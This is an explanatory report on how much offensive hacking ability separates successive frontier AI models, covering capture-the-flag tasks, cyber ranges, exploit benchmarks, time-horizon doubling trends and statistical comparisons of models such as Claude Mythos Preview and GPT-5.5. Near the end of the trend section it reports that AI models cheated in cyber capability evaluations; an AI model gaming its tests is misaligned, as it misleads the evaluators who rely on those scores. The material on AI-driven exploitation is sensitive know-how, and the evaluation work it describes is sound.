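# How much offensive cyber capability separates successive frontier AI models

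## What does it mean to say that one AI model is better at hacking than the last?

Large language models can now do much of the work of breaking into computer systems. They search source code for mistakes, write programs that exploit them, and move between machines once inside a network. Developers, chiefly Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and OpenAI (which makes the GPT models), measure this ability before they release a model. So do two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

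In 2026 developers began to use the results to decide who gets a model. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it only to selected organisations, while its Claude Opus models stayed on general sale. In September OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra but, as Axios reported in *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026), limited access to its strongest cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers. Astra was the first model that OpenAI had judged to be at the "critical" cybersecurity level of its safety framework.

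Restricting access to a new model improves safety only to the extent that the new model is better at hacking than the old one, which people can still use. If the old model can already do nine tenths of the new one's work, the developer has withheld very little. Measuring the difference takes more than comparing two scores, because the result depends on the skill tested, the exact version of the model, and the scale used.

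### Finding a flaw and using it

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. In one common kind, a program writes more data into a stretch of memory than the memory can hold. An exploit is working code or input that uses the flaw to do something unauthorised, such as running the attacker's own commands. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about when someone finds or uses it, so no fix exists yet. After a fix comes out, attackers can still use the flaw against anyone who has not installed the fix.

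Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a research group's review of the public evidence, distinguishes vulnerability discovery (finding flaws) from exploit development (turning a known flaw into a working exploit). An attacker needs both, but a new model can be much better than the last at one and barely better at the other.

Developing an exploit takes many steps, and the measured gap between models depends heavily on which step a tester counts as success. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) graded models on 16 separate capabilities, using 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The lowest capability is reaching the faulty code, the next few amount to crashing the program, and the highest is running arbitrary code. The eight publicly available models routinely reached the code and caused a crash. Only one of them, GPT-5.5, ran arbitrary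 code, and it did so on a single flaw and only inside its developer's own command-line tool. Mythos Preview ran arbitrary code on 18 of the 41 flaws in the standard set-up. If the benchmark had measured progress only as far as a crash, the models would have appeared roughly similar in strength.

Discovery is harder to measure than exploitation. Most tests use flaws that are already public, because the tester has to know the right answer. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, points out in *FrontierCyber* that success on such tests can reflect recall of published write-ups as well as skill. Hunting for real zero-days avoids that problem, but the result depends on the choice of target, the timing, the tools and luck, and nobody can repeat the hunt fairly once the flaw is public. Epoch AI found no public test of discovery in source code that still left room for higher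 scores. The evidence on finding flaws is therefore thinner than the evidence on exploiting them.

### The tests

Capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, the oldest kind of test here, come from human hacking competitions. The model is given a deliberately vulnerable system and must find the weakness, exploit it and retrieve a hidden string, the flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) collected 40 professional-level tasks and rated each by how long the fastest human team had needed, from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. Without hints, the best models of 2024 solved no task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes.

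A cyber range is a larger test in which the model must carry out a multi-step attack on a simulated computer network. AISI built two that recur in this literature. In "The Last Ones", the model starts with a foothold in a corporate network of about 20 machines and must complete 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. The goal, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), is to steal data from a protected internal database. AISI built the second range, "Cooling Tower", around operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as industrial machinery, although parts of it are ordinary IT. Neither range has defenders who fight back, and neither penalizes a model for setting off alarms.

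Other tests use flaws from real software. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can reproduce a flaw from a written description. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) starts one stage later, giving the model an input that triggers the flaw and requiring it to turn that input into a working exploit. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* uses scenarios modelled on real incidents, with simulated employees and several possible routes. The scenarios are private, so a model cannot have seen the answers.

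| Test | What the model gets | What counts as success | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI narrow task suite | 96 self-contained tasks at four skill levels, "technical non-expert" to "expert" | Finding and exploiting the weakness in each task | AISI |
| The Last Ones | A foothold in a simulated corporate network | Steps completed out of 32; full completion | AISI, jointly with CAISI for one model |
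| Cooling Tower | A simulated industrial network | Full completion of the attack | AISI |
| Cybench | 40 competition tasks with starter files | Retrieving the flag | Zhang and colleagues at Stanford; the code is public |
| CyberGym | A description of one of 1,507 known flaws, and the unfixed code | An input that crashes the unfixed program and leaves the fixed one running | Wang and colleagues at Berkeley; developers report their own scores |
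| ExploitBench | One of 41 known V8 flaws, and its fix | Share of 16 capabilities shown, up to running arbitrary code | Lee and Brumley; Anthropic ran the Claude models; CAISI has its own version |
| ExploitGym | One of 898 known flaws, and an input that triggers it | Running unauthorised code through that flaw, proved by a flag | Wang and colleagues; Anthropic helped run two Claude models |
| CyScenarioBench | A private attack scenario of several stages | Completing the whole scenario | Irregular; developers publish scores |

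How success is defined can change a comparison considerably. In ExploitGym, an AI judge rejects any attempt that captured the flag through a flaw other than the intended one. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, an Anthropic publication, give counts with and without this rule. With it, Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times, against 15 for Claude Opus 4.6, a ratio of more than ten. When every captured flag counts, the totals are 226 and 36, and the ratio drops to about six. An attacker would not care which flaw worked, so the second count is arguably the more relevant one, although the first is a cleaner measure of skill at a set task.

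Results also depend on how much effort a model is allowed. Testers usually cap this with a token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write on one attempt (a token is a word or a piece of one). AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task when it wants results comparable with older models, and up to 100 million on its ranges. A full range run at that limit cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at list prices, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Such caps used to matter little because models soon got stuck anyway. But AISI and Irregular found that models since November 2025 can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger, so a low cap now hides part of what the newest models can do.

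A model's score on a timed test depends partly on how long it keeps working. Within ExploitGym's two-hour limit, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks and its predecessor, Opus 4.6, solved 15. But Opus 4.7 stopped after 14 minutes on average and Opus 4.6 after 67, so the newer model's lower score doesn't show that it is worse at hacking. It may have given up on tasks it could have solved.

Safeguards such as refusal training, filters, monitoring and account controls also limit harmful use. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) distinguishes safeguards inside the model, such as trained refusals, from those in the developer's surrounding system. CAISI ran its capability tests with the system's safeguards switched off and the model's own left on. Wang and colleagues likewise ran their main ExploitGym experiments with safeguards disabled, under developers' trusted-access programmes. Most published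 gaps therefore reflect what models can do, which is more than ordinary customers can get from them.

All of this, including the option to withhold a model, assumes that the developer keeps control of it. The developer of a closed model holds the weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and users can reach the model only through the developer's service. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. AISI notes that a developer who has published the weights can no longer monitor use, ban a user or withdraw the model, and that people with the weights can often undo the refusal training.

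Finally, these scores describe a model working alone, whereas uplift is how much more a person or group achieves with a model than without it, or with the new model than with the old. Irregular distinguishes between a model that speeds up a capable attacker and one that lets a beginner run an attack they couldn't have run before. Neither kind of uplift can be inferred directly from a score. A model might double its solo score but add little for an expert who would have succeeded anyway. Measuring uplift requires giving people the same task with different models and comparing their results, which is slower and more expensive than running a benchmark.

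### Which two models?

"Better than the last" usually compares generations. A generation is a release that succeeds an earlier model from the same developer, and it is not a fixed unit. According to 9to5Mac, OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026, after several more releases. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists three versions of Fable 5, all released between June and November 2026. When releases are this close together, the gap between successive models can be small even if the gap over a year is very large.

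Tiers are capability levels that one developer offers side by side, such as Claude Opus below Claude Mythos. When a model is withheld, comparing it with the tier below is often more relevant than comparing it with its predecessor, because the lower tier may be the public alternative. Models with different names can belong to the same tier. *Behold Mythos!* describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as the same model with different limits on what users can do. A lower-tier model can also outperform an earlier model from a higher tier. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that the later and cheaper Claude Opus 5 beats Fable 5 at many tasks.

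Comparisons between checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in its training, have caused the most confusion, because two checkpoints can have the same name. AISI first tested an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and never completed Cooling Tower. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10, so it either matched Mythos Preview or succeeded half as often, depending on the checkpoint. Epoch AI attributes part of the public argument over whether Mythos Preview was exceptional to this confusion. People who called the two models equal were right about the early checkpoint, but Anthropic gave its partners a different one.

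| Model | Developer | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | November 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | February 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | by April 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7 April 2026, selected organisations only |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | April 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | DeepSeek | about April 2026 |
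| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | by May 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | by June 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | Z.ai | 16 June 2026 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | Moonshot AI | 16 July 2026, weights due by 27 July |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | between April and September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | after 9 June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 3 September 2026 |
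| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | after July 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | November 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | by November 2026 |

In the last column, "by" means that results for the model or a successor were already out that month. "After" and "between" show where a model falls relative to the nearest models from the same developer.

### Points, odds and months

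Suppose an old model solves 20% of the tasks on one test and its successor solves 40%, while on another test the old model solves 90% and the successor 98%. Which improvement is larger?

In percentage points it is the first, by 20 to 8. But one can also compare odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds = p / (1 − p)

Going from 20% to 40% raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.67, a factor of 2.7, while going from 90% to 98% raises them from 9 to 49, a factor of 5.4. By this measure, the second step is about twice as large as the first.

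Both answers are correct, and which one matters depends on the use. A criminal who tries the same simple break-in on thousands of targets gets twice as many successes from the first improvement and 9% more from the second. For a long attack, the second improvement matters more. If an attack has 32 steps and each must work on the first try, it succeeds about 3% of the time at 90% reliability per step and about 52% of the time at 98%. At 20% or 40% per step, it almost never succeeds. Real models do retry, so the true contrast is milder.

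On CAISI's overall capability scale, a gain of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task, so the two invented steps come to about 170 and 294 points. The scale uses item response theory, a method also used to score school exams. It gives every task a difficulty and every model an ability, and the difference between the two determines the model's odds of solving the task. This lets CAISI put models on one scale even if they took different tests. It also shows why a single score moves so unevenly. A gain of 400 points raises the success rate from 50% to 91% on a middling task, from 1% to 9% on a very hard one, and from 99% to 99.9% on a very easy one.

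The method needs many tasks to work well. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives Kimi K3 a wider margin of error than the other models because Kimi K3's overall score is based only on ExploitBench. The method also assumes that hacking is roughly a single ability, which is a simplification. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 by 57% to 41% on ExploitBench, but GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on 285 CTF tasks, 71% to 66%, with overlapping margins of error.

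Every scale becomes unreliable near the top of a test. On a 100-task test, going from 98 to 99 solved doubles the odds of success, but one badly worded task could account for the difference. A test is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates models. The highest achievable score can also be well below 100%. Epoch AI judges that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to work from. ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of their flaws permit the required kind of exploit, even with the usual protections off. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws, which is 17% of all 898 but 27% of the roughly 584 that are probably exploitable.

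Models now saturate hacking tests quickly. The best systems scored about 20% on CyberGym when it appeared in June 2025, and a year later Epoch AI considered it essentially saturated. ExploitBench came out in May 2026, and that September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported a score of 100% for the model. Models with very different abilities get similar scores on a saturated test, so a small gap there is weak evidence that the models are close. On the six longest tasks in AISI's narrow suite, for example, Mythos Preview solved all six every time and GPT-5.5 solved five every time, but AISI says the suite has reached the limit of what it can measure for such models.

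A third scale avoids percentages and counts time. An analyst draws a trend line through the scores of past leading models, takes the distance of a new model above the line, and divides it by the line's slope:

months ahead = (score − trend score at release) / (trend gain per month)

If an index has been rising by 20 points a month and a new model scores 100 points above the trend line, the model is five months ahead of trend. Epoch AI applied this method to about fifteen tests and estimated that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

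Months are easy to grasp, and for a restriction they come close to measuring what matters, which is how long defenders have before others catch up. But being ahead of a trend is not the same as having a lead over a particular rival, and the number of months depends on how fast other models improve. If the index in the example speeds up to 40 points a month, the same 100 points equal two and a half months, even though the model hasn't changed. The number also depends on the choice of test. In AISI's tests, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on narrow tasks, but on The Last Ones it matched one released almost seven months earlier.

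## How fast has measured hacking ability grown across model generations?

The most recent public estimate comes from AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published around the start of July 2026. AISI estimated that, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the best models at the time could complete hacking tasks that take a human expert roughly 2 hours. Raising the limit to 50 million tokens increased this to roughly 14 hours. The trend over the previous year was also about 60% steeper at the larger limit.

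These lengths are time horizons: the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a given success rate, here 80%. METR, a research non-profit, developed the measure for software engineering, and AISI applied it to hacking. The measure is useful because its growth can be expressed as a doubling time, which readers can use to estimate the expected gap between two models from their release dates alone.

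### From hacking puzzles to a doubling time

AISI assigns each self-contained task in its narrow suite the time a human expert would need to complete it. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and uses experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs each model on the tasks, under its usual cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, and records how often the model succeeds.

The next step is to draw a curve through those success rates. Models generally do worse on tasks that take people longer, and METR's method assumes that the log of the odds of success falls in a straight line each time the task length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the assumption out as follows:

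log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a human t minutes, α reflects the model's ability, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the value of t at which the curve crosses the chosen success rate. At 50% the odds are 1 and their natural log is 0, so log₂(t) = α/β. At 80% the odds are 4 and their natural log is 1.39, so log₂(t) = (α − 1.39)/β. For illustration, if β were 0.6, the 80% horizon would be 2.3 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, or about a fifth as long.

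AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in the suite.

Finally, AISI takes the models that were the most capable at each point in time, plots their horizons against time, and fits an exponential:

H(m) = H₀ · 2^(m / D)

H₀ is the horizon at the start, m is the number of months since then, and D is the doubling time.

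Choosing a success threshold of 80% instead of 50% changes the horizon a great deal but hardly changes the doubling time. AISI's November 2025 estimate was 8 months at both thresholds. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because, as METR (2026) points out about its own estimates, 80% horizons are not fully independent of 50% horizons when a two-parameter curve cannot fit the top and bottom separately. If the slope β were the same for every model, the two doubling times would be identical. An attacker who gets only one try might care more about a 99% horizon, but according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring that would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

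### From eight months to under five

AISI first described the trend publicly in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. The 50% horizon was under ten minutes in early 2023 and had passed one hour by mid-2025. AISI estimated that the horizon doubled roughly every eight months and called this an upper bound on the doubling time, so growth might have been faster.

In the same report, the best models in late 2023 succeeded on fewer than 9% of attempts at apprentice-level tasks, which need less than a year of experience. Two years later, the best models succeeded on half. That is at least a tenfold rise in the odds of success, or about 400 points on a scale like CAISI's. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model to complete any expert-level task, which typically needs more than ten years of experience.

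In February 2026 AISI estimated a new doubling time of 4.7 months, a little over half the earlier estimate. The earlier trend starts in early 2023, while the new one starts in late 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Leaving out the slower early years shortens the doubling time even if growth didn't speed up that winter. Together, the two estimates suggest that growth became faster around the time reasoning models arrived.

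Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, were well above the 8-month and 4.7-month doubling trends. In May, AISI took no position on whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. In July, it described them as some of the largest jumps it had seen since it began testing. By late October, it had not published a newer doubling time.

The July finding was that the trend is 60% steeper with larger budgets. Dividing the 4.7-month doubling time by 1.6 gives a rough guess of about 2.9 months with those budgets. AISI has not published that figure, and the 4.7 months covers a longer period than the July comparison.

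### The size of an ordinary step

With a doubling time, the expected gap between two releases follows from the time between them:

factor = 2^(months between releases / doubling time)

| Months between releases | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months | Doubling every 2.9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 7 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| 12 | 2.8 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

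Each entry shows how many times as long the newer model's tasks should be compared with the older model's. On the 4.7-month trend, a model released two months after its predecessor should manage tasks about a third longer. With a four-month gap the tasks should be 1.8 times as long, and with a seven-month gap 2.8 times as long.

A model with a longer horizon also succeeds more often on tasks that the old model could already attempt. If the old model completes a task half the time, and β is still the illustrative 0.6, a successor two months later would complete it about 56% of the time, one four months later about 62%, and one seven months later about 71%. An ordinary step between generations is therefore fairly small. If a developer withheld a model two months ahead of its public one, and both were on the trend, the withheld model's success rate would be a few percentage points higher on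 tasks of middling difficulty.

The small steps multiply into a much larger gain over a year. Two and a half doublings turn a one-hour horizon into nearly six hours.

All of this describes the leading edge across developers, and an actual pair of models can differ by more or less. Some releases barely move the leading edge, and others move it by several months' worth at once. Averages also hide reversals. AISI found that on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite, newer models do worse than their predecessors. (Those suites include subjects other than hacking.)

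### How far the April 2026 models stood above trend

AISI bases each time horizon on one suite of tasks, whereas Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index, the Cyber-ECI, by adapting its general Epoch Capabilities Index. Nguyen and Fithian note that the general index and METR's method both use item response theory, the approach behind CAISI's scale. Unlike METR, Epoch AI does not tie ability to human time. It can therefore combine very different tests, but a point on the index has no everyday meaning, so Epoch AI reports its result in months ahead of trend.

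GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead of the trend on that measure (90% confidence interval 1 to 5), compared with 7 months (3 to 13) for Mythos Preview. The intervals overlap between 3 and 5 months, so they alone don't establish which model was further ahead. Epoch AI attributes much of Mythos Preview's lead to large jumps on ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's cyber ranges, and SCONE-Bench, an Anthropic test on smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency).

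This can be converted loosely into task length. Mythos Preview came out two months after Claude Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 was on trend, the step between them equals nine months of ordinary progress, two for the time between releases and seven for Mythos Preview's lead over the trend. With task length doubling every 4.7 months, that is a factor of about 3.8. The ends of Epoch AI's interval give factors of about 2 and 9. The same calculation for GPT-5.5, which came out two months after GPT-5.3-Codex, gives five months, or a factor of about 2.1. In both cases, two months of ordinary progress would have been a factor of 1.3.

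The conversion makes two large assumptions: that the older models were on trend, and that Epoch AI's index and AISI's horizons move together. The index leans towards exploit development, and AISI's suite covers only some of the skills a real attack needs. If the older models were already above the trend, the steps from them were smaller than these factors.

The index also has weaknesses. Epoch AI assembled it from other people's scores, some taken from developers' own reports and some read off published charts. Scoring rules vary between sources. AISI counts single attempts, whereas OpenAI allows a model 12 attempts at each hacking puzzle and 16 at each cyber-range exercise. The method reduces the effect of these differences by comparing models within each benchmark before combining the results. Missing data may matter more. Epoch AI left out Mythos Preview's performance on the Cooling Tower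 range because AISI had not published an average score. Epoch AI had to assume a highest achievable score for ExploitGym, but it found that the results were not sensitive to any ceiling of 50% or more.

### Cross-checks from Lyptus and METR

In a separate time-horizon study of hacking, Lyptus Research, an AI safety research organisation, found that the 50% horizon doubled every 9.8 months across models released from 2019 to 2026, and every 5.7 months among those released since 2024. The study tested models from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Lyptus drew on seven existing benchmarks and built a new dataset of 291 tasks, with time estimates calibrated by ten offensive security professionals. Clark (2026) quotes the main results in *Import AI 452*, a newsletter on AI research.

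Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the two newest closed models, reached horizons of 3.2 and 3.1 hours, above both trend lines. This suggests that they were more capable than was typical for their date, and that part of the spring's progress had already happened by February.

According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, GPT-2's horizon was 30 seconds, and the newest models had two million tokens per task. Going from 30 seconds to 3.1 hours over seven years takes about 8.5 doublings, or one about every 9.8 months, so the endpoints alone nearly reproduce the long-run rate. With ten million tokens, GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon rose to 10.5 hours, so Lyptus, like AISI, thinks testing with its standard token budget underestimates the pace.

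The study grew out of earlier work by Sean Peters. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) used five benchmarks and found a doubling time of about five months, with a 50% horizon of 6 minutes for the best models. At about the same time, AISI put the 50% horizon at over an hour. The two estimated growth rates are similar, but the horizons differ by a factor of ten. *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (Peters, 2025) listed limitations that could explain some of the gap, including "single-shot" evaluations and human times that relied heavily on estimates. A difference between horizons measured by different groups is therefore not, by itself, evidence of progress.

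METR's trend for software engineering is broader, but writing software and attacking it require related skills. AISI calculates from METR's results that 80% horizons have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with Mythos Preview included. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a shorter doubling time of 89 days, about 2.9 months, for the period since 2024. The same calculation on METR's previous set of tasks gave 109 days. The models were the same, but revising the tasks lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

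The agreement among these four groups is some evidence, but their measurements are not independent. Epoch AI's index includes AISI's task suites and two benchmarks that Lyptus ran. AISI and Lyptus both used METR's method and so share its assumptions. Many of the longer tasks in METR's suite were themselves hacking puzzles, according to the essay *How to game the METR plot*, which counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time. Solving one or two more of those 14 would have lengthened a model's horizon considerably.

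### Where the trend is weakest

AISI's suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest is 12 hours. Few experts have been timed on those six. The newest models solve nearly all of them, so the fitted curve barely drops within the range that AISI can test, and AISI has to extrapolate to find where it would fall below 80%. The upper error bars for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are therefore very wide. Without the token cap, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate horizons at all.

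The published figures should be read loosely, because a 2-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model fails at 8-hour tasks. Mythos Preview solved all six long tasks every time within 2.5 million tokens, yet in July AISI put the frontier's 80% horizon at that same budget at roughly 2 hours. Both can be true, because failures on shorter tasks lower a curve fitted to the whole suite, and the 2 hours may be a point on the trend line rather than one model's score.

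Errors in the human completion times could matter more than the small number of tasks, because errors that grow with task length can distort the doubling time. Suppose models appear to go from one-hour to eight-hour tasks in 14 months, which is three doublings, or one every 4.7 months. If experts would really need only four hours for the longer tasks, there were two doublings, or one every 7 months. If every estimate were twice the true time, the doubling time would stay the same, since correcting the error would halve all the horizons. AISI relies on estimates for nearly two thirds of its tasks, compared with 29% for METR.

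Even with perfect timings, multiplying the human time for a task by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data on 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems, replacing the straight line in METR's method with a flexible curve. They found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AI systems than tasks taking 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They did not dispute that horizons had grown exponentially.

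Nobody has shown the same flat stretch in hacking tasks. If it exists there, some of the growth up to 2025 required little improvement in skill because models were crossing that stretch, and the later growth from one hour to several required more improvement than the multiples suggest. Gains in skill could then be accelerating even if the doubling time is constant.

As a sensitivity check, AISI removed one model at a time from a fit that already excluded Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single release produced the trend. Across that range, the expected growth between models four months apart changes only from a factor of about 2.0 to 1.7. The check cannot detect a fault that affects every model, such as biased human times or a cap that holds back newer models more than older ones. It also cannot show whether all the successes were genuine.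 In July, AISI reported cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If newer models cheat more often and the scoring misses it, the measured growth overstates the real growth.

The evidence that the budget cap slows the measured trend is stronger than the evidence for any of the biases that might speed it up. A doubling time of four to six months therefore seems reasonable for tests with fixed, fairly small budgets, and a somewhat shorter one is likely with larger budgets.

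AISI has meanwhile been building harder tests, which produced its newest results. On 1 December 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two models had just solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, which had no planted flaws. AISI has too few ranges to estimate horizons from them, so nobody can yet convert that result into a doubling time.

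## How large was the step to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview two months after releasing Claude Opus 4.6. Two months usually bring a small improvement, but Mythos Preview showed a very large one on tests of exploit development and a moderate one on hacking puzzles. Before the end of April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored about as well on the puzzles and was available to the public. People then argued over whether Mythos Preview had been a leap, often citing different tests and sometimes different versions of the model.

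### Puzzles and simulated networks

AISI tested Mythos Preview before its release on CTF tasks at four levels of difficulty. The model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt at the two lower levels and 50 million at the two higher ones. On expert-level tasks, it succeeded in 73% of attempts. Only this level could still distinguish between the strongest models, since GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI, solved 100% of AISI's easier tasks.

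When AISI tested GPT-5.5, it published expert-level scores for four models, which Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports as follows:

| Model | Successful attempts on expert-level tasks |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% |
| Mythos Preview | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% |

All four percentages are consistent with a set of 21 tasks and five attempts at each, or 105 attempts per model. If that is the right size, GPT-5.5 succeeded 75 times and Mythos Preview 72 times. The gaps to the older models are wider. Mythos Preview had 2.3 times the odds of success of Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.5 had 2.3 times the odds of GPT-5.4.

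Even AISI's results don't settle whether Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 ranks first. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5's safety testing gives AISI's expert-level score for the model as 66.7%, plus or minus 15.9 points, the second-highest AISI had recorded. Mythos Preview scored 73% in one AISI evaluation and 68.6% in another. A change of four or five points is enough to reverse the two models' order, and is well within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 had the highest score when a task counted as solved after one success in five attempts, at 90.5% compared with 71.4% for GPT-5.4.

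AISI gave Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ten attempts each at The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best. Its progress was still rising at the token limit. It failed Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary IT parts, so that result is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

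The newer checkpoint that AISI tested later completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, making it the first model to complete both ranges. AISI's post on those results lists three completions of The Last Ones for GPT-5.5, up from one in OpenAI's earlier report and two in the earlier AISI results that Digital Watch covered. AISI doesn't explain the change in its later post.

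### What ten attempts can show

Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, shows that ten attempts are too few to establish that ability doubled, even though completions rose from 3 to 6.

Suppose the two checkpoints were equally good. Together they completed The Last Ones in 9 of 20 attempts, and if the checkpoint made no difference, those 9 successes could have fallen on any of the 20 attempts with equal probability. There are 167,960 ways to choose 9 attempts out of 20. In 62,120 of them, the split between the two checkpoints is at least as uneven as 3 to 6, in one direction or the other:

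p = 62,120 / 167,960 ≈ 0.37

Two equally good checkpoints would therefore produce a gap this wide more than a third of the time. Researchers conventionally want that figure to be below 5% before they rule out chance. The result is too weak to rank the checkpoints on its own, but it doesn't show that they were equal. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need 40 to 50 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

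The same calculation applies to GPT-5.5, which also completed The Last Ones three times in ten. Cooling Tower adds some evidence, because Epoch AI notes that every other model failed all ten attempts on it. Across both ranges, the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 20, which gives a p of about 0.08. This is suggestive but short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and combining two different ranges is a crude method.

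The range results are stronger evidence of an improvement over Opus 4.6. The newer checkpoint completed the full attack six times and Opus 4.6 never did (p ≈ 0.01), so the newer checkpoint was almost certainly better at it. The early checkpoint's three completions would not establish an improvement alone (p ≈ 0.21), but that checkpoint also got six steps further than Opus 4.6 on average.

### Turning known flaws into exploits

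Anthropic's most quoted comparison used flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147. Mozilla fixed them in the next version. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published on the day of the announcement, reported that Opus 4.6 had turned those flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and gained partial control in 29 more attempts.

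Almost all of those 181 exploits used the same two flaws, according to Anthropic's system card, the report on a model's testing that accompanies its release. The test allowed five attempts from each of 50 groups of crashes, 250 in total, and the model could choose which crash to develop into an exploit. When Anthropic repeated the test without those two flaws, Mythos Preview's success rate fell from 72.4% to 4.4%, and Opus 4.6's from 0.8% to about zero, according to *Firefox 147*, a third-party summary of the system card's charts.

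The step looks much smaller when counted by distinct flaws. Mythos Preview could exploit four, and Opus 4.6 could exploit one, unreliably. Mythos Preview was better at recognising the most useful flaws and exploiting them repeatedly, but "181 against 2" mostly measures how reliably it could exploit two particular flaws. The test also left out the browser's sandbox, which isolates a compromised page from the rest of the computer, so a success did not mean breaking into a normally protected browser.

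ExploitBench kept its target's standard defences enabled. Lee and Brumley gave every model three runs at each flaw and counted the best result. They tested Opus 4.7 but not Opus 4.6.

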